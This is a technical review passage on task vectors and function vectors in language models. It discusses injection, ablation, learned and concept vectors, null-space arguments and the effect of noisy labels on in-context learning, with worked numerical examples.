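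Wessel extracted one function vector per rule from Gemma 2-2B and added it to prompts containing only the first two words of a pattern. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 86%. With the vector still added, disabling nine later "retrieval" heads, which fetch the word to be copied, reduced accuracy to 13%. Disabling seven earlier heads that normally infer the rule instead reduced it only to 65%, and had no effect on ABB. The vector could thus replace much of the earlier heads' output, but the model still needed the later heads to produce an answer.

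This fits the division between inferring a concept and applying it. But Wessel describes the vector as input to a circuit that already exists in the model's weights, which is also compatible with the steering reading. Wessel also multiplied the injected vector by 25, because the improvement levelled off at about that strength. In an ordinary run, the same heads contribute their outputs without this amplification, which is a reason for caution about treating the injected vector as a natural representation.

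### Removing heads from ordinary runs

Injection does not show whether the model uses the same components when it has demonstrations. Ablation tests this by disabling components during an ordinary run. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) applied ablation to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared function-vector heads, ranked by Todd and colleagues' causal measure, with induction heads, which earlier studies had credited with in-context learning.

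An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", the head attends to B. To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. For each token in the second copy, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

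The two groups hardly overlapped. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures. But function-vector heads still typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, and the reverse was also true. Removing one group could therefore remove some of the other mechanism as well. To prevent this, Yin and Steinhardt used the following design:

1. Rank all heads by one of the two scores.
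2. Leave out any head in the top 2% on the other score.
3. Replace the outputs of the highest-ranked remaining heads, from 1% to 20% of all heads, with their average outputs over the task data.
4. Measure accuracy on 19 tasks that played no part in the ranking, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. The gap between function-vector and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either group had about the same effect. Without step 2, removing induction heads also lowered accuracy, probably because some of them were also function-vector heads.

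Earlier studies had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Researchers call both this quantity and accuracy "in-context learning", but only the accuracy test involves inferring a task from demonstrations.

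The comparison is somewhat biased toward function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for their effect on correct answers, but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens, so we would expect function-vector heads to matter more for accuracy. Testing on separate tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Their ablation is also less specific than the removal test described earlier. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages and measured accuracy, which shows that the heads are important but doesn't test whether they carry a posterior.

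In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in three models based on a three-billion-parameter design. One was a standard transformer, one had gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy than induction heads. But removing many induction heads did more damage in the depth-grown and looped models than in the standard one, so the relative importance of the two kinds of heads depends on how a model is built.

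An ablation can also miss components that work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads in three small Pythia models, using a different selection method from Todd and colleagues. The models had to label pairs of numbers according to a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeded seven. Some heads supported the correct label and others suppressed it. In one setting with the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25, and removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together had almost no effect. The model was only 54.6% accurate on this two-choice task, so such opposition may matter less where in-context learning works well.

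### Vectors learned without demonstrations

The founding papers extracted their vectors from runs with demonstrations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, instead trained a vector. They added it to a hidden state while the model processed a query alone, such as "I like this movie. Sentiment:", and used gradient descent to adjust the vector, but not the model's weights, to make the correct answer more probable. The training data consisted of queries with correct answers, but the prompts never contained demonstrations from which the model could infer a concept.

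The table gives average accuracies on seven datasets for Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The datasets include antonyms, capitals and four classification tasks. With eight demonstrations and no added vector, the model scored slightly under 80%.

| Where the vector goes | Extracted hidden state | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
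| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The extracted hidden states did worse here than in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, partly because the table fixes the layer in advance while Hendel and colleagues chose the best one. But the learned vectors did better than the extracted ones at every layer, and even late in the network they retained some of their effect. (Where there are several positions or layers, each has its own learned vector.)

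The learned vectors worked at other positions and depths, which makes it harder to defend the latent-concept reading by arguing that gradient descent found the vector for the true concept, perhaps a cleaner version than the model can infer from eight demonstrations. If the model reads the concept from a particular place, a vector should work mainly there. The learned vectors also clustered by task, even though no demonstrations went into them. We should therefore expect any vectors trained to produce different tasks to cluster, so clustering doesn't show that a model inferred them.

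Yang and colleagues found that the direction of a learned vector depends strongly on the answer words. In two of their datasets, SNLI and RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the labels are "true" and "false". The vectors learned from these two datasets were moderately similar. The SNLI vector scored 46% on RTE and between 0% and 1.3% on the other five datasets. Guessing between the two labels would do about as well as 46%, though Yang and colleagues count this score as transfer. The vector seems to have transferred the answer words but not the ability to choose correctly between them.

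### How later layers act on the vector

Yang and colleagues also investigated how the vector changes the output, using a dataset of film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". They injected many slightly altered copies of a learned vector θ and recorded how the final hidden state changed. A single matrix W described the change well:

h′ − h ≈ Wθ

Here h is the final hidden state without the vector, and h′ is the final hidden state with it. The matrix W is the same for every review, so the vector shifts all the final hidden states in roughly the same way. This is surprising because the layers between the injection and the final hidden state contain many nonlinear steps.

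A constant shift can still produce different answers for different inputs. Suppose that after a favourable review the model gives "positive" a score of 2, "negative" a score of 1 and an irrelevant word a score of 6, so it outputs the irrelevant word. If the vector adds 6 to both labels, their scores become 8 and 7, and the model answers "positive". If an unfavourable review reverses the two label scores, the same shift produces "negative". The model's label scores already distinguished the reviews, and the vector only raised them enough for the model to answer with a label.

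To test the linear description, Yang and colleagues used W to construct a vector that would raise the scores of both labels together but contained no information about which reviews were positive. At most layers, this vector was about as accurate as the learned one. So for this task, raising the scores of the two labels is enough, as expected under the steering reading.

The matrix W combines a rotation with a stretch. Vectors injected early decode to random tokens, but the following layers rotate them towards the answer words. Vectors injected late already point roughly towards those words, and the remaining layers mostly change their size. The vectors affect the output mainly through attention heads. When Yang and colleagues disabled the 10% of heads that mattered most for this effect, accuracy fell far more than when they disabled a random 10%.

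These findings qualify Todd and colleagues' explanation of why function vectors lose their effect in late layers. They suggested that the vectors trigger nonlinear computations in those layers, and that late injection leaves too few layers to complete them. Learned vectors can act late without such computations, at least for sentiment. But antonyms must require more than a constant shift, because a shift that is the same for every query would favour the same words after "hot" and "tall".

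### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how directions that a model doesn't normally use can mislead researchers searching for the part of a hidden layer that represents a variable. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), they studied patches that replace the value along one direction with its value from another run and leave everything else unchanged.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

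Suppose we patch a run with x = 1 using the value from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with x = 5. The patch appears to have replaced the input, but it did not change the third unit, which carries the input. The output changed because the difference in the disconnected first unit activated the dormant second unit.

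Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using the earlier task of naming the recipient in a sentence about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching one direction inside a multilayer perceptron reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Patching the entire perceptron layer slightly strengthened the correct preference, so the layer didn't normally carry this information. But when they took a direction in the hidden state after that layer and removed the part that the relevant later attention heads don't read, it still had a strong effect.

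Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that, by the same test, the third unit in the toy network also counts as illusory, although everyone agrees that it carries the input. Part of that unit's direction cancels out in the output step. Removing this part and repeating the patch from x = 5 to x = 1 raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. A large drop after such a removal is therefore not enough to show that a direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy distinction is artificial, because rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one.

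Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2, where the perceptron patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. A patch can greatly reduce a small preference without reversing it. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the answer, so one could matter without reversing the answer alone. Both groups agree that the hidden state after the perceptron layer carries information about name order and that the layer itself carries little or none. But they disagree about what to call directions that work only under intervention, and about how to detect them.

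The argument applies differently to each kind of task vector. Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with one from a real run, so their method doesn't combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Adding a function vector to an existing hidden state could combine the two. The argument applies most strongly to learned vectors, because gradient descent can find any direction that improves the answers, whether or not activations vary along it in ordinary runs.

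### Sufficiency, use and content

Successful injection shows that a vector is enough to make the model perform a task, given the rest of the network. Ablation shows that the model uses a component in ordinary runs. A component could pass both tests without encoding a rule. Suppose a few heads wrote only "answer with 'positive' or 'negative'" into the hidden state. Injecting their output would make the model classify reviews, and removing them would make it perform worse with demonstrations, even though other parts of the network distinguished good reviews from bad ones. To find out what a vector encodes, researchers have to vary the concept while keeping the answer words and format fixed, or keep the concept fixed while changing the format.

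## Different vectors for the same task

Researchers can get many different vectors for one task, depending on their prompts and methods, and some point in unrelated directions. This is unexpected if a task vector encodes the concept the model has inferred, since the concept is the same each time. How much this counts against the latent-concept reading depends on whether the differences between the vectors affect the model's answers.

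### Directions that have no effect on the output

Venkatesh and Kurapath base their argument on a simple fact about matrices. If we add a small vector v to a hidden state, the model's output scores (the numbers it converts into next-token probabilities) change by approximately Jv. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how fast each output score changes with each component of the hidden state. Suppose another vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

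J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. Any multiple of v₀ is also in the null space, so one such direction is enough to give infinitely many vectors with the same effect as v.

For example, suppose a hidden state has three components and the outputs depend only on the first two. The table compares four vectors by their effect and by their cosine similarity to (2, 1, 0). Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

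| Vector | Effect on the outputs | Cosine with (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1) | 0.41 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 2, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0 |

The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have exactly the same effect, although their cosine is only 0.41. Vectors with the same effect can even be orthogonal, as (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −5) are. But (−1, 2, 0) is orthogonal to v = (2, 1, 0) and has a completely different effect, so a vector can be orthogonal to v without being in the null space.

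Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more data can't resolve this ambiguity, because the outputs contain no information about a component that doesn't affect them. This holds only if the component has no effect on the output for any prompt. The Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, and on another prompt the outputs might depend on the second and third components. The outputs would then differ, because (2, 1, 0) would produce (1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) would produce (1, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that v₀ has to lie in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt. They expect prompts to share such directions because the model's weights determine them, but whether prompts do share them is an empirical question.

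It is also unclear how large a real model's null space is. A language model typically has about 50,000 output scores and 4,000 components in each hidden state, so every direction could affect some score. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that only a few directions matter much, 57 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. However, they estimated these numbers from how hidden states vary, not from the Jacobian, and the two can differ. In the copying network that Makelov and colleagues used, one hidden unit was always zero but would have changed the output if activated.

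The proof also holds only where the linear approximation does. It applies to small additions at a single layer, and a large v₀ could move the hidden state into a region where the Jacobian is different.

### Tests with random additions

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether steering vectors are interchangeable in practice, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. They studied five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For formality, one prompt might ask for a professional email about quarterly performance, and its counterpart for a text to a friend about the same thing. The steering vector v was the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of prompt. They then added a random vector orthogonal to v and compared how strongly the generated texts showed the trait with and without it.

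Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. The differences were negligible (by convention, below 0.2), including on prompts with new topics and genres. They concluded that each steering vector belongs to a large family of equivalent ones.

But the random vectors had a length of 1. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found that function vectors in the same Llama model had an average length of 16.4. If v is about that long, adding a unit vector at right angles turns it by 3.5 degrees, so its cosine with the original is 0.998. We would expect two vectors that similar to have similar effects whether or not the model has a null space.

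An earlier version of the experiments, on formality, politeness and humour, had another form of the same problem. It scaled the random vector so that the sum was about as long as v. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding a vector at right angles to v gives a sum longer than v, so the two lengths can be close only if the added vector is small relative to v.

That version also steered the models with the random vectors alone. Averaged over ten random vectors for each trait, the texts scored 96–101% as high as those produced with v. The null-space argument predicts the opposite, even though this result looks like strong evidence for interchangeable vectors. A vector in the null space, like (0, 0, 5) in the example, does nothing by itself. If the random vectors were in the null space, then v did nothing either, since the scores were about the same. Otherwise, the null-space argument doesn't explain the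 scores.

The simplest explanation is that neither kind of vector moved the traits much, since there is no particular reason a random direction would make a text formal. The scores without steering would show whether this is right, but Venkatesh and Kurapath's tables don't give them. In their test of different steering strengths, a gap of 0.022 in formality was less than 2.5% of the score, so the texts already scored about 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which left little room for any vector to raise the score.

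For Qwen, Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that orthogonal vectors of the same length as v changed the output scores about as much as v did. They suggest that these changes were incoherent and averaged out without shifting the trait. This is plausible, but if so, the two vectors are equivalent only by a coarse measure such as overall formality. An antonym vector has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall", so incoherent changes to the output scores could easily make it fail.

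### Orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024), whose result Nadaf cites, provide a stronger example because their vectors clearly had an effect. They found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that made a model write code, even in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

They started with one such vector for layer 8 of a small Qwen chat model. They used gradient descent to look for a second vector that was orthogonal to the first but led to the same activations at layer 16, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. These vectors continued to produce code, with some exceptions, until the researchers had found about 800.

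All 800 vectors could work through a single direction at layer 8 that controls whether the model writes code, so the model need not have 800 separate ways of representing "write code". The squared cosines between this direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 vectors share the total equally, each can have a cosine of about 0.035 with the direction. A longer vector can make up for a small cosine. The original vector had a length of 7 and the later ones a length of around 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 extends 0.7 units along the controlling direction, as far as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

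Two other observations fit this explanation. Some of the later vectors stopped working when Goldman-Wetzler shortened them to length 7. The average of several coding vectors, scaled back up, also produced code, as we would expect if averaging preserved a shared component and cancelled the rest. But the explanation requires the rest of a vector about three times as long as the original to have almost no effect on the model, which would be surprising.

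The example shows that two vectors can be orthogonal and still share the relevant component. It is weaker evidence about which directions the model normally uses, because these vectors, like Yang and colleagues' learned task vectors, came from gradient descent and not from ordinary runs.

### Function vectors from different prompt formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared vectors from ordinary runs. They used seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple → fruit"), causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each concept appeared in three formats:

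- open-ended questions in English, such as "Q: hairy A:"
- open-ended questions in French or Spanish
- multiple-choice questions in English, with four options and a letter as the answer

They wrote 50 prompts for each concept and format and ran them on four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They extracted function vectors with Todd and colleagues' method, except that they ranked attention heads by their average effect over all three formats and made a separate vector for each prompt.

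The vectors depended much more on the format than on the concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though they covered seven concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt.

The vectors still grouped by format when Opiełka and colleagues had the model answer multiple-choice prompts with a word from the list instead of a letter, so the letters don't explain the grouping. The use of different heads for different formats doesn't explain it either. Three heads ranked among the ten most important in every format, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Within the multiple-choice prompts, however, the outputs of these heads grouped by concept.

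Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", not "antonym". Near-orthogonality alone doesn't establish this. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a concept part with length 1 and a format part with length 3, and that all these parts are orthogonal to one another. Every vector then has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10, and the cosines are

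- same format, different concepts: 9/10 = 0.90
- same concept, different formats: 1/10 = 0.10

This matches the reported pattern well, even though the concept part is identical in every format, because the format part is large enough to hide it. One could find the concept part by subtracting the average vector for each format and comparing what remains.

Another of their experiments suggests that the heads carry some information that works across formats. They took a head's average output from correct prompts in one format and inserted it into prompts in another format, where the inputs and outputs were mismatched. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 when its output was moved from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended English ones. The increase was 0.41 from French to English open-ended prompts, but only 0.01–0.02 from open-ended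 to multiple-choice prompts. The successful transfers could occur because the outputs contain a concept part that is shared across formats, or because later layers respond in the same way to several different codes for one concept.

### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs do stay similar across formats, using a method called representational similarity analysis:

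1. For each attention head, calculate the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts.
2. Make a second table with a 1 for every pair that shares a concept, whatever its format, and a 0 for every other pair.
3. Rank the heads by how well the two tables correlate.
4. Add up the outputs of the top heads to get a "concept vector".

These heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads but were mostly different heads. In every model, the top five of one kind included none of the top five of the other, and the two top-20 sets shared at most four heads.

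Since the method selects heads for grouping prompts by concept, it's no surprise that concept vectors group by concept. Steering is a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two translations from English into French. The models usually continued with a translation. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector from each format:

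| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The bracket comes before an answer letter in the multiple-choice prompts. The function vectors therefore carried over the language or layout of their original prompts, while the concept vectors favoured the English antonym each time. In a version with Spanish antonyms, concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, so they seem to promote the antonym relation while the prompt determines the language.

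"Salty" is a favourable example, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the strength of the vectors and the number of heads. Across all concepts, concept vectors were more consistent than function vectors but had smaller effects when the formats matched. They had almost no effect on prompts with only a query, and the concept-vector heads did not stand out in any test of causal effect. Opiełka and colleagues infer that concept vectors can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests but can't start one.

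The steering vector from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds of "opposite" by nine, would behave in much the same way. It can change the answer if a prompt makes two concepts equally likely. But if the odds start at 1 to 999, because nothing in the prompt suggests antonyms, they rise only to 1 to 111, and the answer stays the same. So a concept vector that fails on a query without demonstrations can't replace them, as a task vector has to, but it may still be related to the model's belief in the concept.

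### Transfer between templates

Nadaf found that vectors transfer well between differently worded prompts, which seems to conflict with these results. The experiments covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it in the other seven, which gave 4,032 directed pairs in total. The results for the base version of Llama 3.1-8B were typical:

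| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Plural | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Capital city | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Colour of an object | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |

Among tasks where steering worked at all, changing the template reduced performance by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Transfer between styles, such as from a natural sentence to function notation, worked as well as transfer within a style.

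The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted whether one vector would work in the other's template. Differences between tasks explained 40–58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1%. How well a vector worked in its own template was a much better predictor. The vectors for spelling a word backwards were among the most similar to one another yet rarely worked, so similarity is not enough for success. Vectors with less similar directions can also work as well as more similar ones.

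Changing the template alters a prompt less than the changes Opiełka and colleagues made. In all eight antonym templates, the correct next word is an English antonym. With a multiple-choice prompt, the model has to compare options and give a letter, and with a French prompt it has to give a French word. A vector could work in all eight templates and still carry information about the language or the type of answer, because neither changes between them.

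The two studies also extracted their vectors differently. Nadaf took the average hidden state for prompts with demonstrations and subtracted the average for prompts in the same template without demonstrations. In the earlier example with a concept part and a format part, this subtraction would remove much of the format part. Opiełka and colleagues added up head outputs without subtracting anything. The extraction method may therefore explain some of the difference between their results.

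Nadaf's results are also weaker evidence for a shared concept than the small losses suggest, because the templates state the task. For example, "The opposite of hot is" conveys the concept without a vector. For antonyms, plurals, past tense and Spanish, the Llama model was right about half the time without steering. The vector may have needed only to make the model answer directly instead of continuing the sentence in some other way. Tasks with higher accuracy before steering also tended to have higher accuracy after it, and Nadaf concluded from this that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. A stricter test would put an antonym vector into a template that asks for a synonym. If the model then gave antonyms, the task information would have to come from the vector.

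### Steering towards answers that decoders can't find

Nadaf also used the logit lens to test whether the correct answer is readable in the model's intermediate layers. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Nadaf checked whether the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most probable, using prompts with neither demonstrations nor an added vector.

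In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. For capital cities in the base Llama model, the best vector gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found at most 5.6% of the answers. A decoder that first rescales and shifts each component of the hidden state did hardly any better. A small neural network trained to read out the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases.

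As a control for the neural network, Nadaf trained the same kind of decoder on randomly reassigned answers. On the colour task, the original decoder put the right colour in its top ten more than 80% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there were so few colours to choose from. The original decoder's score therefore doesn't show that it decoded the colours of objects from the hidden states.

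The vectors themselves didn't point towards the answers either. When Nadaf applied the output step to them, correct answers made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, averaged over each model's tasks. Even vectors with more than 90% accuracy mostly gave unrelated word fragments. Nadaf takes this as evidence that function vectors encode instructions for a computation that later layers carry out.

This is compatible with the latent-concept reading, since "give the opposite" is a rule and we wouldn't expect a vector that encodes it to contain the word "cold". But any vector that works by changing the computations in later layers could look just as meaningless where it is injected. The result is mainly evidence against the simplest steering account, in which a vector directly favours certain output words, and Todd and colleagues had already found evidence against that account.

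The design of the main tests also helps explain the gap between steering and decoding. They use hidden states from runs without the vector, where the model usually didn't give the right answer. The base Llama model named the correct capital in only 8% of such runs, so we would expect the lens to find few capitals.

Nadaf repeated the lens test after injection, with mixed results. For object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the share of readable answers rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals in Llama, it reached only 7.8% at any layer. That low figure is hard to reconcile with 88% steering accuracy, because at the last layer the lens is the same as the model's normal output step. The scoring may explain much of the difference. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens test counted only the answer's first token in the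 next position. If the model wrote "the city of Paris", it would pass the steering test but could fail the lens test.

### Does non-uniqueness rule out a concept?

One could argue from these findings against the latent-concept reading as follows:

1. Many different vectors make a model perform the same task.
2. The model's outputs therefore can't show which of them is the right one.
3. So none of them is the model's representation of the concept.

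The claim that many vectors have the same effect is true of the coding vectors, and approximately true of the vectors from Nadaf's templates. But the function vectors that Opiełka and colleagues compared had different effects, steering the model towards an English word, a French word or a bracket.

When two vectors really do have the same effects, the outputs can't favour one over the other, but researchers can also look at the hidden states. Suppose that the third component of the hidden state is always 0 in ordinary runs. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) still have the same effect, but the model produces only the first by itself. Extracting vectors from real runs provides this kind of evidence, as do interchange interventions. If the third component varies in ordinary runs without affecting anything, researchers don't need to choose between the vectors.

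The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Suppose the first component stores the natural logarithm of the odds for "opposite" against "associated word", while the third depends on the length of the prompt and has no effect on the output. With odds of 9 to 1, the first component is about 2.2. A short prompt might give (2.2, 1, 0) and a long one (2.2, 1, 5). These different vectors encode the same posterior. The part they share identifies it, and researchers can declare the difference irrelevant in advance.

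A shared part doesn't support the latent-concept reading either. Many different vectors also raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" by the same amount, and none of them has to represent the rule for classifying reviews. If the latent-concept reading is right, the shared part must change with the evidence for each concept. Researchers can check this most directly in small transformers for which they know the correct posterior.

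Differences that change the answer are a more serious problem, because they can't be dismissed as irrelevant. An antonym vector from French prompts that produces "sucré" does something different from one from English prompts that produces "sweet". On the broad definition of a concept, which includes the format, the French function vector works correctly, but it then does not identify the general relation between a word and its opposite.

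If the concept is only that general relation, a function vector also contains at least some information about the format. The concept vectors fit this narrower definition better, but they induce the task poorly compared with function vectors. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it. Alternatively, the concept-vector heads might belong to a separate backup mechanism. Disabling them while the model processes demonstrations would help decide between these possibilities. If the function-vector heads depend on them, the function-vector heads' outputs should change and accuracy should fall.

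## Vectors extracted from demonstrations with wrong labels

If a task vector encodes the posterior, wrong labels in the demonstrations should change it by an amount that we can calculate in advance.

### How far wrong labels should move the posterior

Take a task with two labels and two concepts that disagree on every input, such as an ordinary labelling and its reverse. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong. A label that fits the ordinary labelling has a probability of 0.8 under that concept and 0.2 under the reverse, so it multiplies the odds by 4. A label that doesn't fit divides them by 4. If the odds start even, then after eight right labels and two wrong ones they are

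4⁸ / 4² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1

Despite the two wrong labels, the concept is almost certain. But if the next label comes from the same unreliable source, it also has a 20% chance of being wrong, so the correct posterior predictive gives the right label a probability of 0.80, even when the concept is certain.

A learner usually has to infer the noise rate from the same demonstrations. Suppose it first treats every rate from 0 to 50% as equally likely. It can't also allow higher rates, because the ordinary labelling with 80% of labels wrong is the same as the reverse labelling with 20% wrong. The predictions then follow the coin formula from earlier, (h + 1)/(n + 2), with right labels in place of heads. After eight right labels out of ten, the right label has a probability of 9/12, or 0.75, and the odds for the concept are only about 30 to 1. After 80 out of 100, the concept is practically certain,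 but the probability of the right label is still 0.79.

| Wrong labels out of ten | Odds for the concept, noise rate known to be 20% | Probability of the right label | Posterior for the concept, noise rate inferred | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 0.80 | 99.95% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 65,536 to 1 | 0.80 | 99.4% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.80 | 96.7% | 0.75 |
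| 3 | 256 to 1 | 0.80 | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.76 | 72.6% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

The right label is the top answer in every row except the last, so accuracy alone would barely reflect the noise. If a vector from a prompt with two wrong labels restored both the accuracy and the confidence of a clean prompt, it would encode the mapping from inputs to labels but not the noise rate, so it would not encode the full posterior predictive.

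These numbers are based on the assumption that the query's label is as unreliable as the others. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small transformers reached an accuracy of 1.0 on clean queries even when 20% of the labels in their context were flipped. When the query labels were equally noisy, accuracy could not exceed 0.8. A model trained to predict clean labels therefore need not lower its confidence to 0.8. Pretrained language models learned from text in which errors can occur anywhere, so the assumption of a noisy query label probably suits them better.

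### Random labels in ordinary prompts

Early evidence suggested that models hardly use the labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0–5 percentage points. With GPT-J, demonstrations whose labels were all wrong kept 97% of the benefit of correct ones on multiple-choice tasks, but less on classification tasks. Other changes usually had larger effects. Taking the inputs from unrelated text lowered performance by 3–16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when the models predicted labels directly.

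The Bayesian account can accommodate some of this. In Xie and colleagues' version, the concept also generates the inputs, the label words and the format, so these are still evidence for the task when the labels are random. Random labels on a two-label task favour neither the ordinary mapping nor the reversed one, so the ordinary mapping remains more probable because it has the higher prior.

Labels that are all wrong are harder to explain. If a learner assumes that 20% of labels are wrong, each wrong label favours the reverse mapping by 4 to 1, so 16 of them favour it by 4¹⁶, or more than four billion to 1. The learner's prior for the correct mapping would have to outweigh those odds. If it assumes that 45% are wrong, the same 16 labels favour the reverse mapping by only about 25 to 1. A model that keeps the correct mapping despite wrong labels may therefore have a strong prior or assume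 a high noise rate, or it may not use the labels as evidence at all.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that models do use the labels. They measured accuracy and log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. With Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered the log-likelihood on all nine of their tasks. On film reviews it fell by 0.51, which means the typical probability of the correct label fell to about 0.6 times its previous value. Models could also learn which of two people had written a private message, a task that can't have appeared in their training text.

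Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. The earlier experiments didn't measure probabilities, used only 16 demonstrations and relied mostly on smaller models, and on some tasks performance may have been close to guessing even with correct labels.

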